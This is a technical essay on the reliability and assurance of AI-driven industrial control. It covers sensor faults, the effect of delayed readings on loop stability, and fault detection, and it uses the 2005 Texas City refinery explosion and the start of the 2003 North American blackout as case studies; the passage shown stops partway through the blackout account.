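# Reliability and Assurance of AI-Driven Control in Industrial Machinery

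## What a controller knows about its machine

Industrial control keeps a machine or production process at a desired condition by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. The condition might be the level in a boiler, the temperature in a reactor or the speed of a conveyor. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns a measurement into an adjustment. Over the past decade, researchers and, more recently, makers of control equipment have begun to obtain that rule by fitting it to data or by letting software find it through trial and error in a simulator. A controller that uses such a rule is called a learned controller. It is reliable to the degree that its actions remain acceptable in the conditions the plant actually meets. Assurance is the tests, monitors and backups that give operators grounds to rely on it.

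A controller computes each action from data delivered by sensors and networks, and that data can be wrong, late or missing while the machine keeps running. Engineers faced this problem long before anyone added AI. Learned controllers have the same problem, and their behaviour is also hard to predict outside the conditions they were trained in.

### Measure, decide, act, repeat

The basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the operator wants, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, makes the correction, and the loop repeats.

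Feedback makes up for a good deal of ignorance about a machine, provided the measurements are good. In a water tank with a set point of 2 metres, for example, a float measures the level and a controller adjusts a valve on the outlet. When the float reads 2.1 metres, the controller opens the valve wider, the level falls, and the float measures it again. The controller doesn't need exact figures for the flow at each valve opening, because the next measurement exposes any error and the next correction reduces it.

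The usual control rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates the bottom layer of control, but its performance depends on tuning, which is hard when a process is complex or changes over time. This difficulty is one of the main reasons to use learned controllers.

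A slow loop that controls product quality can also set the temperature target for a faster loop, which in turn sets the steam flow target for a still faster one. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, so how recent a reading must be to count as fresh differs from loop to loop.

### The layers of a plant, and where AI sits

Engineers usually draw a plant as a set of numbered levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses levels 0 to 5 and gives examples of AI at each.

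Field devices, the sensors and actuators, are the lowest level of a control system. Their main role in AI is to supply data. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), one level up, are industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs. Engineers call each cycle a scan. Some modern PLCs also run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state.

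The distributed control system (DCS) sits above the local controllers. It is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a whole process plant. A supervisory controller in the DCS sends set points to the local controllers and collects their data. CISA's example at this level is a model that checks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operators, who then decide what to do.

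The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa announced a new version of its CENTUM control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, with "AI control" and "AI estimation" as standard functions (press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). The control function uses reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes over many trials. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), operators follow the function from their usual screens as they would a PID loop, and it runs as a block inside the field control station, the same unit that executes the ordinary loops. A learned rule in that position moves valves directly. Le Fil IA is a French news service whose AI agents write and publish without prior human review, so its account of where the function runs deserves less confidence than the launch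 itself.

At the next level, production scheduling software determines what to make and when, and adjusts the set points of the layers below to suit prices and demand. Researchers have also studied reinforcement learning at this level. Bloor and colleagues propose a hierarchical design in which a learned agent sets the economic schedule and a conventional optimiser beneath it enforces the plant's constraints. The agencies' other site-level examples are models that predict maintenance needs from stored data and models that advise operators.

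In December 2025, CISA and its partners placed large language models and AI agents at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where they typically work on data exported from the plant. Vendors have since brought such products closer to the control room. In June 2026, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. In July, Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) relayed Emerson's claim that its agents help operators resolve issues faster. Such announcements are good evidence of what companies sell, but not of how the products behave when a sensor fails.

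The safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate so that a failure in the ordinary control system could not disable it, though some newer designs let the two communicate. The case for using AI is weakest in this system. CISA and its partners conclude that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant, because they can produce plausible but false information.

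### Controllers, models, estimators and planners

"AI control" covers several different arrangements, and bad information harms each of them by a different route.

A reinforcement-learning controller is a policy: a function that takes a description of the machine and returns an action. Training searches for the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_t(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\right],$$

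where $x_t$ is the state of the machine at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action, and $\phi_t$ is a cost the designer chooses, such as distance from the set point plus energy used. The designer can add constraints, for example that the temperature must stay below a limit with at least a given probability. Bloor and colleagues caution that the common mathematical framework for such constraints satisfies them only on average, which is typically too weak for engineering. Once training ends, the policy maps input to action in one pass. A false level reading goes in and a valve position comes out, with no intermediate forecast that an operator could inspect.

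Other systems put a learned model inside an optimiser. The model predicts what the machine would do under each candidate action, and the optimiser searches for the action with the best predicted result. Model predictive control works this way, whether the model comes from physics or from data. Operators can check the predictions against what the machine actually does. But because the optimiser selects for the best prediction, it tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

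A learned estimator, or soft sensor, uses measured temperatures, pressures and flows to compute a quantity that no instrument measures quickly enough, such as the concentration of a product. Yokogawa's AI estimation function is of this type, and Le Fil IA describes a display that shows how much weight each input carries in the result. The estimator doesn't move anything itself, but if a controller receives the estimate in the same form as a measurement, an error in one thermometer affects the valve while appearing to be a change in the estimated quantity.

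The newest arrangement is the language-model planner, which turns a task described in ordinary words into a sequence of commands or a control program. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a sorting program from a text description. Fixed logic then ran the program, with coloured lights standing in for the conveyor, sensor and robot arm. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with a real conveyor, camera and robot. Their design calls for fixed rules that determine which AI outputs the program accepts, how long it waits for them, and what it does if they are invalid, delayed or missing. Commissioning still exposed weaknesses in the agents' diagnostic reasoning and in their checks of physical behaviour. Issuing commands while the line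 is running is harder, because the line may change before the model finishes generating its output.

### State, observation and four faults

Machine state is the physical and logical condition of a machine at one moment, such as its levels, temperatures, valve positions, and whether a line is paused. An observation is the set of numbers about that state that the controller has received. Textbook formulas, including the one above, often write the policy as a function of the state $x_t$, but a real controller has only the observation. The observation leaves out much of the state even when every instrument works. For example, a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, and nobody fits hundreds of instruments to it.

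In the tank, the observation might be a single number from the float. The state also includes the true position of the outlet valve, any blockage in the pipe, and the hand valve that a maintenance crew closed an hour ago. Four faults can make the controller compute the wrong action for the tank.

A **wrong value** is a reading that never matched the machine's actual state. If the float sticks, or someone calibrated it for a different liquid, it may report 2 metres when the level is 3. Catching this requires checking the level against other evidence, such as the flows in and out.

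A sensor reading is **stale** if it was correct when taken but no longer describes the machine when the controller uses it. A stale reading looks normal, so it can be detected only from a timestamp.

A **missing value** is a reading that never arrives, for example because the network drops a message or the instrument loses power. A program that needs a number in every slot must fill the gap, commonly with the last value received. The old value then looks like a current reading unless a timeout flags it.

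The fourth fault is **a machine that differs from the model**. Every reading may be exact and current, but a worn valve may now pass half the flow that the designer's simulator assumed. Engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for machine behaviour that the model leaves out altogether. Bloor and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty within a known model, such as a disturbance of unknown size, which a designer can represent as a range of values and train the controller to handle. The difference between machine and model can also grow after installation. CISA and its partners list model drift among the main risks, since changes to a production process can make an accurate model inaccurate.

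Accidents and attacks produce the same symptoms, and a controller responds to the number it receives whatever the cause. NIST's list of possible incidents on plant networks includes delayed information and inaccurate information sent to operators.

### What an old reading does to a tank

Of the four faults, age is the easiest to underestimate, because each number is true. A small calculation shows the damage it can do.

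Let $e$ be the tank's error, its level minus the set point, in centimetres, and let the controller act once a minute. At each step $k$ it takes the reported error, multiplies it by a fixed number $K$ (the gain), and sets the valve so that the level falls by that amount over the next minute. With $K = 0.7$ it removes 70% of the error it sees. If the reading is $d$ steps old, the error follows

$$e(k+1) = e(k) - K\,e(k-d).$$

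With fresh readings, $d = 0$, the error simply shrinks by a factor of $1-K$ each minute, and it dies away for any $K$ between 0 and 2. For older readings the condition is tighter:

$$0 < K < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}.$$

The biologists Simon Levin and Robert May published this result in 1976. *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) restates it in the sine form, and *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) proves a two-dimensional version that includes it as a special case.

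The formula follows from the condition that a swing neither grows nor dies out. Substituting $e(k) = \lambda^k$ into the equation gives $\lambda^d(\lambda - 1) = -K$, and the error dies out if every solution $\lambda$ has size below 1. At the edge of stability, a solution has size exactly 1, so $\lambda = e^{i\omega}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant, not the error, and $\omega$ is the angle the swing advances per step. The size of $\lambda - 1$ is then $2\sin(\omega/2)$, so $K = 2\sin(\omega/2)$. Matching the angles on the two sides of the equation gives $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$ for the slowest such swing, which is the first to appear as $K$ rises. Substituting this angle into the expression for $K$ gives the limit.

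For delays of $d = 0$, 1, 2 and 10 steps, the limits are 2, 1, 0.618 and about 0.15. For long delays the limit is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest correction the controller can safely make.

Now fix $K$ at 0.7 and start with a tank that has stood 10 cm too high for several minutes, so that all the old readings are 10 as well. The first ten values of the error are:

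| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step old | 10.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | −6.1 | −3.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Two steps old | 10.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | −11.0 | −13.1 | −10.3 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 13.8 | 15.6 |

With fresh readings, the tank settles in about four minutes. With readings one minute old, it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. With readings two minutes old, the swings grow. In the bottom row, the tank is only 3 cm too high after the first step, but the controller is still working from the old reading of 10, so it lets out another 7 cm of water, and then another 7. When the reading of 3 arrives, the tank is already 11 cm too low, and the controller drains it further. The successive peaks are −13.1, 15.6 and, at step 14, −18.2 cm.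 If the rim is 20 cm above the set point, the tank overflows at step 18, even though the sensor is accurate and the controller has followed its rule exactly.

In a real tank, the valve can open only so far, which limits the swings, and an engineer who knows about a two-minute delay will choose a smaller $K$. The dangerous case is a delay that grows after tuning. In this example, one extra minute of delay is enough to keep the loop from settling.

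The age of data is the whole time between a measurement and the action based on it, so extra minutes can come from several places. NIST describes control centres that poll remote equipment at set intervals, and gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. With 60-second polling, a reading can be nearly a minute old before the next one replaces it, so a loop that acts every 30 seconds would sometimes use data almost two steps old. Transmission and the model's computing time add to this delay, and good security practice can add more. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the plant network through one-way transfers and audited buffers, which denies an attacker a path back in, but readings wait in each buffer. That wait hardly matters for a maintenance forecast, but for a controller it becomes part of $d$.

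### How long a reading stays usable

Simple arithmetic gives a limit on age. Take the distance between the last reading and the nearest dangerous value, and divide it by the fastest rate at which the machine can move toward that value:

$$t_{\text{usable}} = \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{fastest rate of change}}.$$

Suppose a reactor must stay below 95 °C and can heat up by at most 0.5 °C per second. After a reading of 80 °C, the reactor needs at least 30 seconds to reach the limit, so polling every 5 seconds is ample but polling every 60 seconds is too slow. After a reading of 92 °C from the same sensor on the same network, the reactor could reach the limit in as little as 6 seconds. A single timeout for all conditions is therefore either too strict far from the limit or too lax near it.

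In practice, the margin has to cover thermometer error and valve delay as well as the age of the reading. If the thermometer may be off by 1 degree and the cooling valve takes 4 seconds to act, the reading of 92 °C leaves (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 seconds, just enough time for the valve to act. The controller would have to start cooling at once, even if the reading were new.

The rate in the rule's denominator must be the worst the machine can physically reach. The recent trend can't supply it, because a reactor that has been steady for an hour can still run away. A model that omits the runaway reaction will give a rate that is too low, which makes the calculated usable time too long. The time stamp must come from the sensor or something close to it, because a stamp that the network applies on arrival makes a delayed reading look new. The rule protects a limit but doesn't guarantee smooth control,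 because a reading well within its usable time can still be old enough, at a high gain, to make the level oscillate.

### What training on fresh data leaves out

Suppose that reinforcement learning picks the tank's gain $K$ in a simulator where every reading is up to date, and that training penalizes the squared error at each step. The best choice is $K = 1$, which removes the whole error in one step. A cautious $K$ of 0.2 still leaves about 1.1 cm of the original 10 cm after ten steps, so it receives a larger penalty and has no offsetting benefit in that simulator.

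The winning controller then goes into a plant where readings arrive one step old. $K = 1$ is exactly the stability limit for that delay, so the level swings indefinitely between 10 cm too high and 10 cm too low. With readings two steps old, an initial error of 10 cm grows to 40 cm within eight steps. A real policy has thousands of adjustable numbers instead of a single gain, but it is under the same pressure. Bloor and colleagues note that ordinary formulations of reinforcement learning do not inherently address guarantees of stability.

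A policy also cannot respond to anything outside its inputs. If it receives a level reading but not the reading's age, a reading of 10 produces the same action whether it is a second or an hour old. Adding age as an input does not help if it was always zero in training, because the policy's response to any other value is then arbitrary. Similarly, a controller trained only on complete data will treat whatever number fills a gap as a measurement.

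Designers can train a controller to handle delay if they expect it. Bloor and colleagues cite work by Ma and others on a polymerisation reactor, where the learned controller needed past data added to its inputs to cope with delays in the process. In the tank example, a controller with a record of its own commands can subtract the 7 cm it has already ordered out from the old reading of 10 cm to get the true error of 3 cm. This assumes that the valve carried out the command. If the valve has stuck, the correction is wrong, and two of the four faults now act together. Training on a range of delays teaches the controller caution over that range but leaves longer delays untested. This is one reason engineers also put an independent check around a learned controller that can replace its action when the machine gets too close to a limit.

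## A false level reading: the Texas City refinery, 2005

An explosion struck BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, while human operators were restarting a distillation tower. They had filled the tower to the top while its level instrument showed a plausible reading that slowly fell. AI played no part, but a learned controller in their place would have received the same false reading. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) tested the instruments afterwards, and its *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the reading with the true level for much of the morning.

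### Three hours of filling

The tower separated a liquid hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. It was 170 feet (52 m) tall and 12.5 feet across, but the start-up procedure called for only about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. The level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the lowest 9 feet. Once the liquid was above that span, the transmitter could not show that the level was still rising.

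The night crew began filling at 2:15 a.m. At 3:09 an alarm tied to the transmitter sounded as the reading passed 72%, or 7.6 feet. A second alarm, on a separate switch, should have sounded at 7.9 feet but did not, probably because worn and misaligned parts had jammed the switch. The lead operator stopped filling when the transmitter read 99%, or 8.95 feet, but the liquid was at 13.3 feet. Operators routinely filled past the level set in the procedure because they worried that a sudden drop would leave the furnace with too little flow and damage it. In 15 of the 19 start-ups since April 2000, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range.

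The day crew resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about where to send the products, the operator at the control board closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. Feed came in at about 20,000 barrels a day, and the CSB concludes that probably nothing flowed out. As the furnace warmed the tower, the level reading fell from 97% to 78%, and the operator expected a drop during heating. The first alarm had been on since some time in the night, so it gave no new information. The second stayed silent, which seemed to confirm the reading.

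By 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid had compressed the remaining gas and raised the pressure. The crew blamed overheating, vented gas, cut the furnace fuel and started to open the outlet valve. Liquid began leaving the tower at 12:59. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so draining the tower also heated its contents faster. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil, and at 1:14 it spilled into the vapour pipe at the top.

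That pipe ran 148 feet down to the relief valves. The liquid in it added about 43 pounds per square inch, raising the pressure at the valves from 21 to about 64, above their settings of 40 to 42. The valves released about 51,900 gallons in six minutes into a drum whose stack opened straight to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited at 1:20. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around nearby office trailers and injured 180 other people.

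The CSB blames the company's organisation as much as its equipment. Years of budget cuts had reduced maintenance and training, the board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level. Even with these problems, a correct level reading would have given the crew more than three hours' warning.

### Why the reading fell while the level rose

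The transmitter contained a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid, and measured how much the liquid's buoyancy lightened it. While the displacer is partly submerged, a higher level increases the buoyancy. Once it is fully submerged, adding more liquid above it does not change the reading, which then depends only on the liquid's density.

In tests after the accident, a fully submerged displacer read 100% in liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The raffinate had a specific gravity of 0.67 at outdoor temperature, but only about 0.55 at the 300 °F that the tower's base reached. The flooded instrument should then have shown

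$$100\% \times \frac{0.55}{0.705} = 78\%,$$

and 78% is what the screen displayed at 1:04 p.m., when the true level was 158 feet. The falling number recorded the heating of the liquid. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different fluid, and the technicians said they didn't have access to it anyway.

Simple validity checks would have passed this signal because it stayed within the instrument's range, changed at a believable speed, and did not freeze at one value. Only a comparison with other evidence could have shown that the reading was wrong.

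### What the flows implied

Liquid that enters a tower and doesn't leave must raise the level. If $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows and $A$ is the tower's cross-sectional area, the expected change over a time $\Delta t$ is

$$\Delta h = \frac{(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A}.$$

A circle 12.5 feet across has an area of about 123 square feet, and 20,000 barrels a day is about 4,680 cubic feet an hour. With the outlet shut, the level rises 38 feet an hour and crosses the transmitter's 5-foot span in eight minutes.

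The table starts this calculation at 9:51 from the transmitter's reading of 8.85 feet. It assumes a constant feed of 20,000 barrels a day and no outflow. The residual is the indicated level minus the expected level.

| Time | Indicated level | Level expected from flows | Residual | Level reconstructed by CSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft (93%) | 63 ft | −54 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft (88%) | 84 ft | −76 ft | 98 ft |
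| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft (80%) | 118 ft | −110 ft | 140 ft |

The rough estimate falls below the reconstruction mainly because it ignores thermal expansion. CSB calculated that the liquid would have reached 143 feet by 1:13 p.m. without heating, and that heating raised it to 161 feet. The two columns are not independent, because the investigators also used the flow records. But those records were available during the start-up, and anyone could have done the rough calculation from them by 10 a.m.

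The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day with the outlet valve shut. Using that false figure in the balance reduces the expected rise to 30 feet an hour, which still leaves no doubt that the tower is filling.

Nobody calculated the balance between inflow and outflow, partly because the control system displayed them on separate screens and didn't do the calculation itself. BP's training didn't cover it either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended showing balance summaries on control screens after a similar overfilling at Texaco's Milford Haven plant in 1994.

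### Checks that catch a bad sensor

Sensor errors include bias, a constant offset; drift, an offset that grows slowly; and noise, random scatter around the true value. A common-cause failure corrupts or disables several instruments at once. Each of the usual checks works poorly on at least one of these problems.

**Duplicate instruments** are the most direct check. If two gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the plant can't tell which. With three, it can vote by taking the middle value, which stays near the truth when any one gauge is biased or drifting and also reduces noise. Voting doesn't catch an error that all the gauges share. Three copies of the Texas City transmitter with the same calibration would all have read 78%.

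The tower already had three sources of level information: a transmitter, an alarm switch, and a sight glass (a window for reading the level by eye). The glass had been too dirty to read for years. Leaking isolation valves had kept technicians from repairing the transmitter and probably from cleaning the glass, and leaks also delayed work on the switch. An instrument that works on a different principle gives better protection against a shared calibration error. The CSB suggests a pressure transmitter at the bottom of the tower, where it would respond to the weight of all the liquid above it.

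**Balances** compare instruments that measure different things. Data reconciliation extends the idea to a whole plant by adjusting every measurement $x_i$ to a value $\hat{x}_i$ so that all the balances close, while keeping the adjustments as small as possible relative to each meter's uncertainty $\sigma_i$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ \sum_i \left(\frac{\hat{x}_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to the balances.}$$

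The three relevant Texas City measurements, in barrels a day, were 20,000 in, 4,100 out, and a nearly constant level, which implies no accumulation. Inflow therefore exceeds outflow plus accumulation by 15,900. If all three measurements are equally uncertain, reconciliation spreads the gap evenly and returns 14,700 in, 9,400 out and 5,300 accumulating. These figures balance, but all three are wrong. The adjustments are still large enough to indicate a bad meter, since each is more than ten times the uncertainty if the meters are accurate to within 500 barrels a day. Identifying which meter is bad takes further evidence, such as the valve's position. Averaging over time reduces noise, but a balance check misses any bias or drift smaller than the meters' combined uncertainty, as well as errors from a common cause that cancel each other out.

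**Model residuals** apply the same logic where no simple balance exists. A model might predict the pressure in a tower from its temperatures and flows, and an alarm sounds when the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted pressure, exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be wide enough to allow for noise, so the alarm misses small biases and the early part of a drift. A faulty thermometer that feeds both the controller and the model can leave the residual near zero. Wear in the machine also looks like a bad sensor, because the model's parameters no longer fit.

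**Learned anomaly detectors** infer the normal relationships from data. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built one for a simulated chemical plant using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the patterns in which measurements usually vary together. They fitted it to 3,040 samples of normal operation, each with 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. The detector keeps 23 patterns, the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, and computes how far a new standardised sample $\mathbf{z}$ lies from any combination of them:

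$$Q = \left\| \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^{\mathsf{T}} \right\|^2.$$

If temperature and pressure have always risen together, a high temperature with a low pressure gives a large $Q$, even if each value is ordinary on its own. A second statistic detects samples that follow the usual patterns but lie unusually far from the average.

Such a detector can miss a bias or a common-cause error that was already present in its training data, and it can come to treat a slow drift as normal if engineers keep refitting it to recent data. Noise in the training data also makes it less sensitive. The Texas City start-ups would have been poor training data because the transmitter was usually flooded. The detector can also raise a false alarm when a healthy plant enters a state absent from its training data, which is common during start-up.

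### False alarms against delay

Raising the threshold on a residual reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose, for illustration, that a check runs once a minute and the residual's ordinary scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 foot. A threshold of 3 feet gives about four false alarms a day, while a threshold of 5 feet gives about one every three years.

The Texas City residual grew by 0.64 feet a minute, so it would have crossed 3 feet in about five minutes and 5 feet in about eight. The higher threshold is worth the three-minute delay because operators will believe the alarm.

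A slow drift is harder to catch. If one gauge drifts from a second by 0.1 feet an hour, they take 30 hours to differ by 3 feet and 50 hours to differ by 5. Averaging the last hour's 60 readings cuts the scatter to about 0.13 feet, so a threshold of 0.65 feet keeps false alarms rare and catches the drift in about seven hours. The same average would take 11 minutes to catch the Texas City fault, because most of the readings in it would predate the fault. A plant can run both checks. Flow balances also need an occasional restart from a trusted level, since a 1% error in this tower's feed meter would add nearly 0.4 feet of error an hour to the calculated level.

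Smoothing sensor readings can also worsen decisions inside the control loop. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 building zones with drifting carbon dioxide sensors. The controllers followed simple threshold rules, and the benchmark controller knew the true concentration. A rule that used raw readings disagreed with the benchmark in 2.59% of decisions. Using the median of the last three readings, which were 15 minutes apart, raised that to 6.31%, almost as much as multiplying the drift by eight (7.00%).

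Air quality and energy use hardly changed in any of these cases. The simulated rooms respond slowly, and a wrong decision near the threshold does little harm there. A tower filling at 38 feet an hour gives a controller much less room for error.

### Learned systems with biased sensors

Feedback can hide a sensor bias from anyone who watches only the controlled variable. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), which concerns a device that makes hydrogen from water, explains that the measurement is the true value plus a fault plus noise, and that an uncorrected controller drives the measurement, rather than the true value, to the set point. The screen then shows the variable at its set point, but the actuator settles in an unusual position, which is evidence of the fault. This is a good reason to include controller outputs in a detector, as Vyas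 and Mercangöz did.

In one fault in their simulated plant, a reactor pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low. The set point is 3.0 bar, so when the fault begins, the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes a vent to raise the pressure. The reading would return to 3.0 bar only when the true pressure reached 4.2 bar. At 4.0 bar, however, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents, and a second one shuts the plant down at 4.35 bar. The interlocks work because the simulation gives them the true pressure. It leaves out common-cause failures like the one at Texas City, where the backup alarm failed along with the transmitter.

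Vyas and Mercangöz placed language-model agents above the ordinary controllers and ran 20 scenarios that combined ten kinds of fault. Without the agents, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models, and some check on each proposed action, 5 to 8 did. That is close to the best possible result, because in four of the scenarios no single action the researchers tried prevented a stop.

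With the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the number of stops depended on the type of check. There were 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules tested each action against evidence, authority and procedure, and 15 when a language model acted as judge. These totals also include pump failures and leaks, so they are better evidence about checking actions than about spotting biased sensors. The simulated plant also paused while the agents worked, so slow answers did not affect the results.

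An estimator that keeps learning can tolerate some instrument errors, but it may do so by learning the errors themselves. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) used published data to simulate a laboratory in which a learned model picks each next experiment. In one test, where every measurement was off by 20%, the best policy that kept updating its model needed about 3.2 measurements to reach its target. A model that started out perfect but never updated needed 7.3 when the error was in one direction and 5.8 when it was in the other.

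However, the test expressed the target in the same distorted units, so the updating model only had to match the instrument's readings. It would have missed a target set in true units by a wide margin. Similarly, an estimator that kept updating on the Texas City transmitter could have become very good at predicting the false reading of 78%.

Recognizing a false reading takes information from outside the sensor. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that retraining a drifting estimator can take hours or days, during which its errors can affect control, alarms and scheduling. It proposes using a language model to assess, from shift logs, maintenance records and process signals, whether an error comes from the measurement or the process. Texas City's records described the level transmitter as "troublesome" months before the accident. But they also showed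 work orders for the high-level alarm as closed, although maintenance workers told the CSB that nobody had completed those repairs.

### Many sensors or one

Learned controllers can use dozens of measurements, while an ordinary loop uses one, and some evidence suggests that learned controllers are robust. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a simulation of a chemical reactor with several inputs and outputs, in which conventional PID control failed to hold the product concentration, while reinforcement-learning agents tracked it quickly and accurately. However, the controllers in that simulation had to handle a process that changed over time, not a faulty sensor.

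Whether extra sensors dilute an error depends on how the controller uses them. If ten gauges measure the same level and the controller averages them, a 10-foot error in one moves the average by 1 foot. But most sensors in a plant measure different things. In a simple linear policy, command $i$ is

$$u_i = -\sum_j K_{ij}\, y_j,$$

so a bias $b$ in reading $y_j$ shifts every command by $-K_{ij}\,b$. Nothing forces training to keep those weights small.

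In the reactor with the low-reading pressure sensor, a single loop wrongly closes one vent. A policy that sets all the controls at once might also increase the heating, which produces more hydrogen, and its mistakes would all raise the true pressure. Unlike a single loop, though, such a policy has the information to detect that the pressure reading doesn't fit the temperatures and flows. It can learn to use that information only if its training includes wrong readings.

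Two experiments on fluid flow are indirectly relevant. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), an ordinary neural-network policy with several sensors lost performance when the sensors moved from their training positions, while a version trained on varied layouts continued to perform well. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tested a simple one-signal rule extracted from a learned controller, and the rule kept its benefit with noise of up to 59% of that signal's normal variation. Extra sensors are therefore not always needed to handle noise, which tends to cancel over time, but a bias doesn't cancel. Neither experiment settles the question, because neither gave a multi-sensor policy and a single loop the same biased reading.

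A single control loop might well have prevented the overflow at Texas City. The start-up procedure called for automatic level control at 50%, and the false reading never fell below 78%, so the controller would have kept the outlet open. With a set point of 85%, the same controller would have begun closing the outlet when the reading dropped below 85%, which happened sometime between 11:50 and 12:42 that day. A policy trained to imitate the refinery's past start-ups would have learned from operators who often ran the valve by hand and kept the level high.

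## An outdated and incomplete picture: the 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread through parts of eight U.S. states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It cut off about 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand in an area with some 50 million people, and parts of the United States were without power for four days. This case, too, predates AI control. People ran the grid with conventional software, and two of their tools failed in ways that would also mislead an automatic controller. The regional coordinator's program for computing the grid's condition used an outdated list of lines in service. The local utility's alarm software stopped without notice, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

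### Two failures in one afternoon

The utility, FirstEnergy, supplied the Cleveland and Akron area through a few large 345-kilovolt (kV) lines and a weaker underlying 138 kV network. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and several others, and a second coordinator, PJM, covered neighbouring areas. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the times below, all p.m. The percentages are each line's load relative to its emergency rating.

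| Time | MISO's state estimator | FirstEnergy's alarms | 345 kV lines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Results stop matching measurements | Working | |
| 1:07 | Fixed by hand, automatic runs left off | Working | |
| 2:02 | Not running | Working | Stuart–Atlanta, outside FirstEnergy's area |
| 2:14 | Not running | Last valid alarm | |
| 2:40 | Switched on again, fails to solve | Silent | |
| 3:05 | Fails to solve | Silent | Harding–Chamberlin (44%) |
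| 3:32 | Staff check line status with PJM | Silent | Hanna–Juniper (88%) |
| 3:41 | Working, run by hand | Silent | Star–South Canton (93%) |
| 3:42 | Working, run by hand | Operator reports the fault | |
| 4:04 | Automatic runs restored | | |
| 4:06 | Working | | Sammis–Star, and the cascade begins |

MISO's first problem was that its estimator's model still listed a 230 kV line as connected when the line was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes so that he could correct the entry. He corrected it but went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

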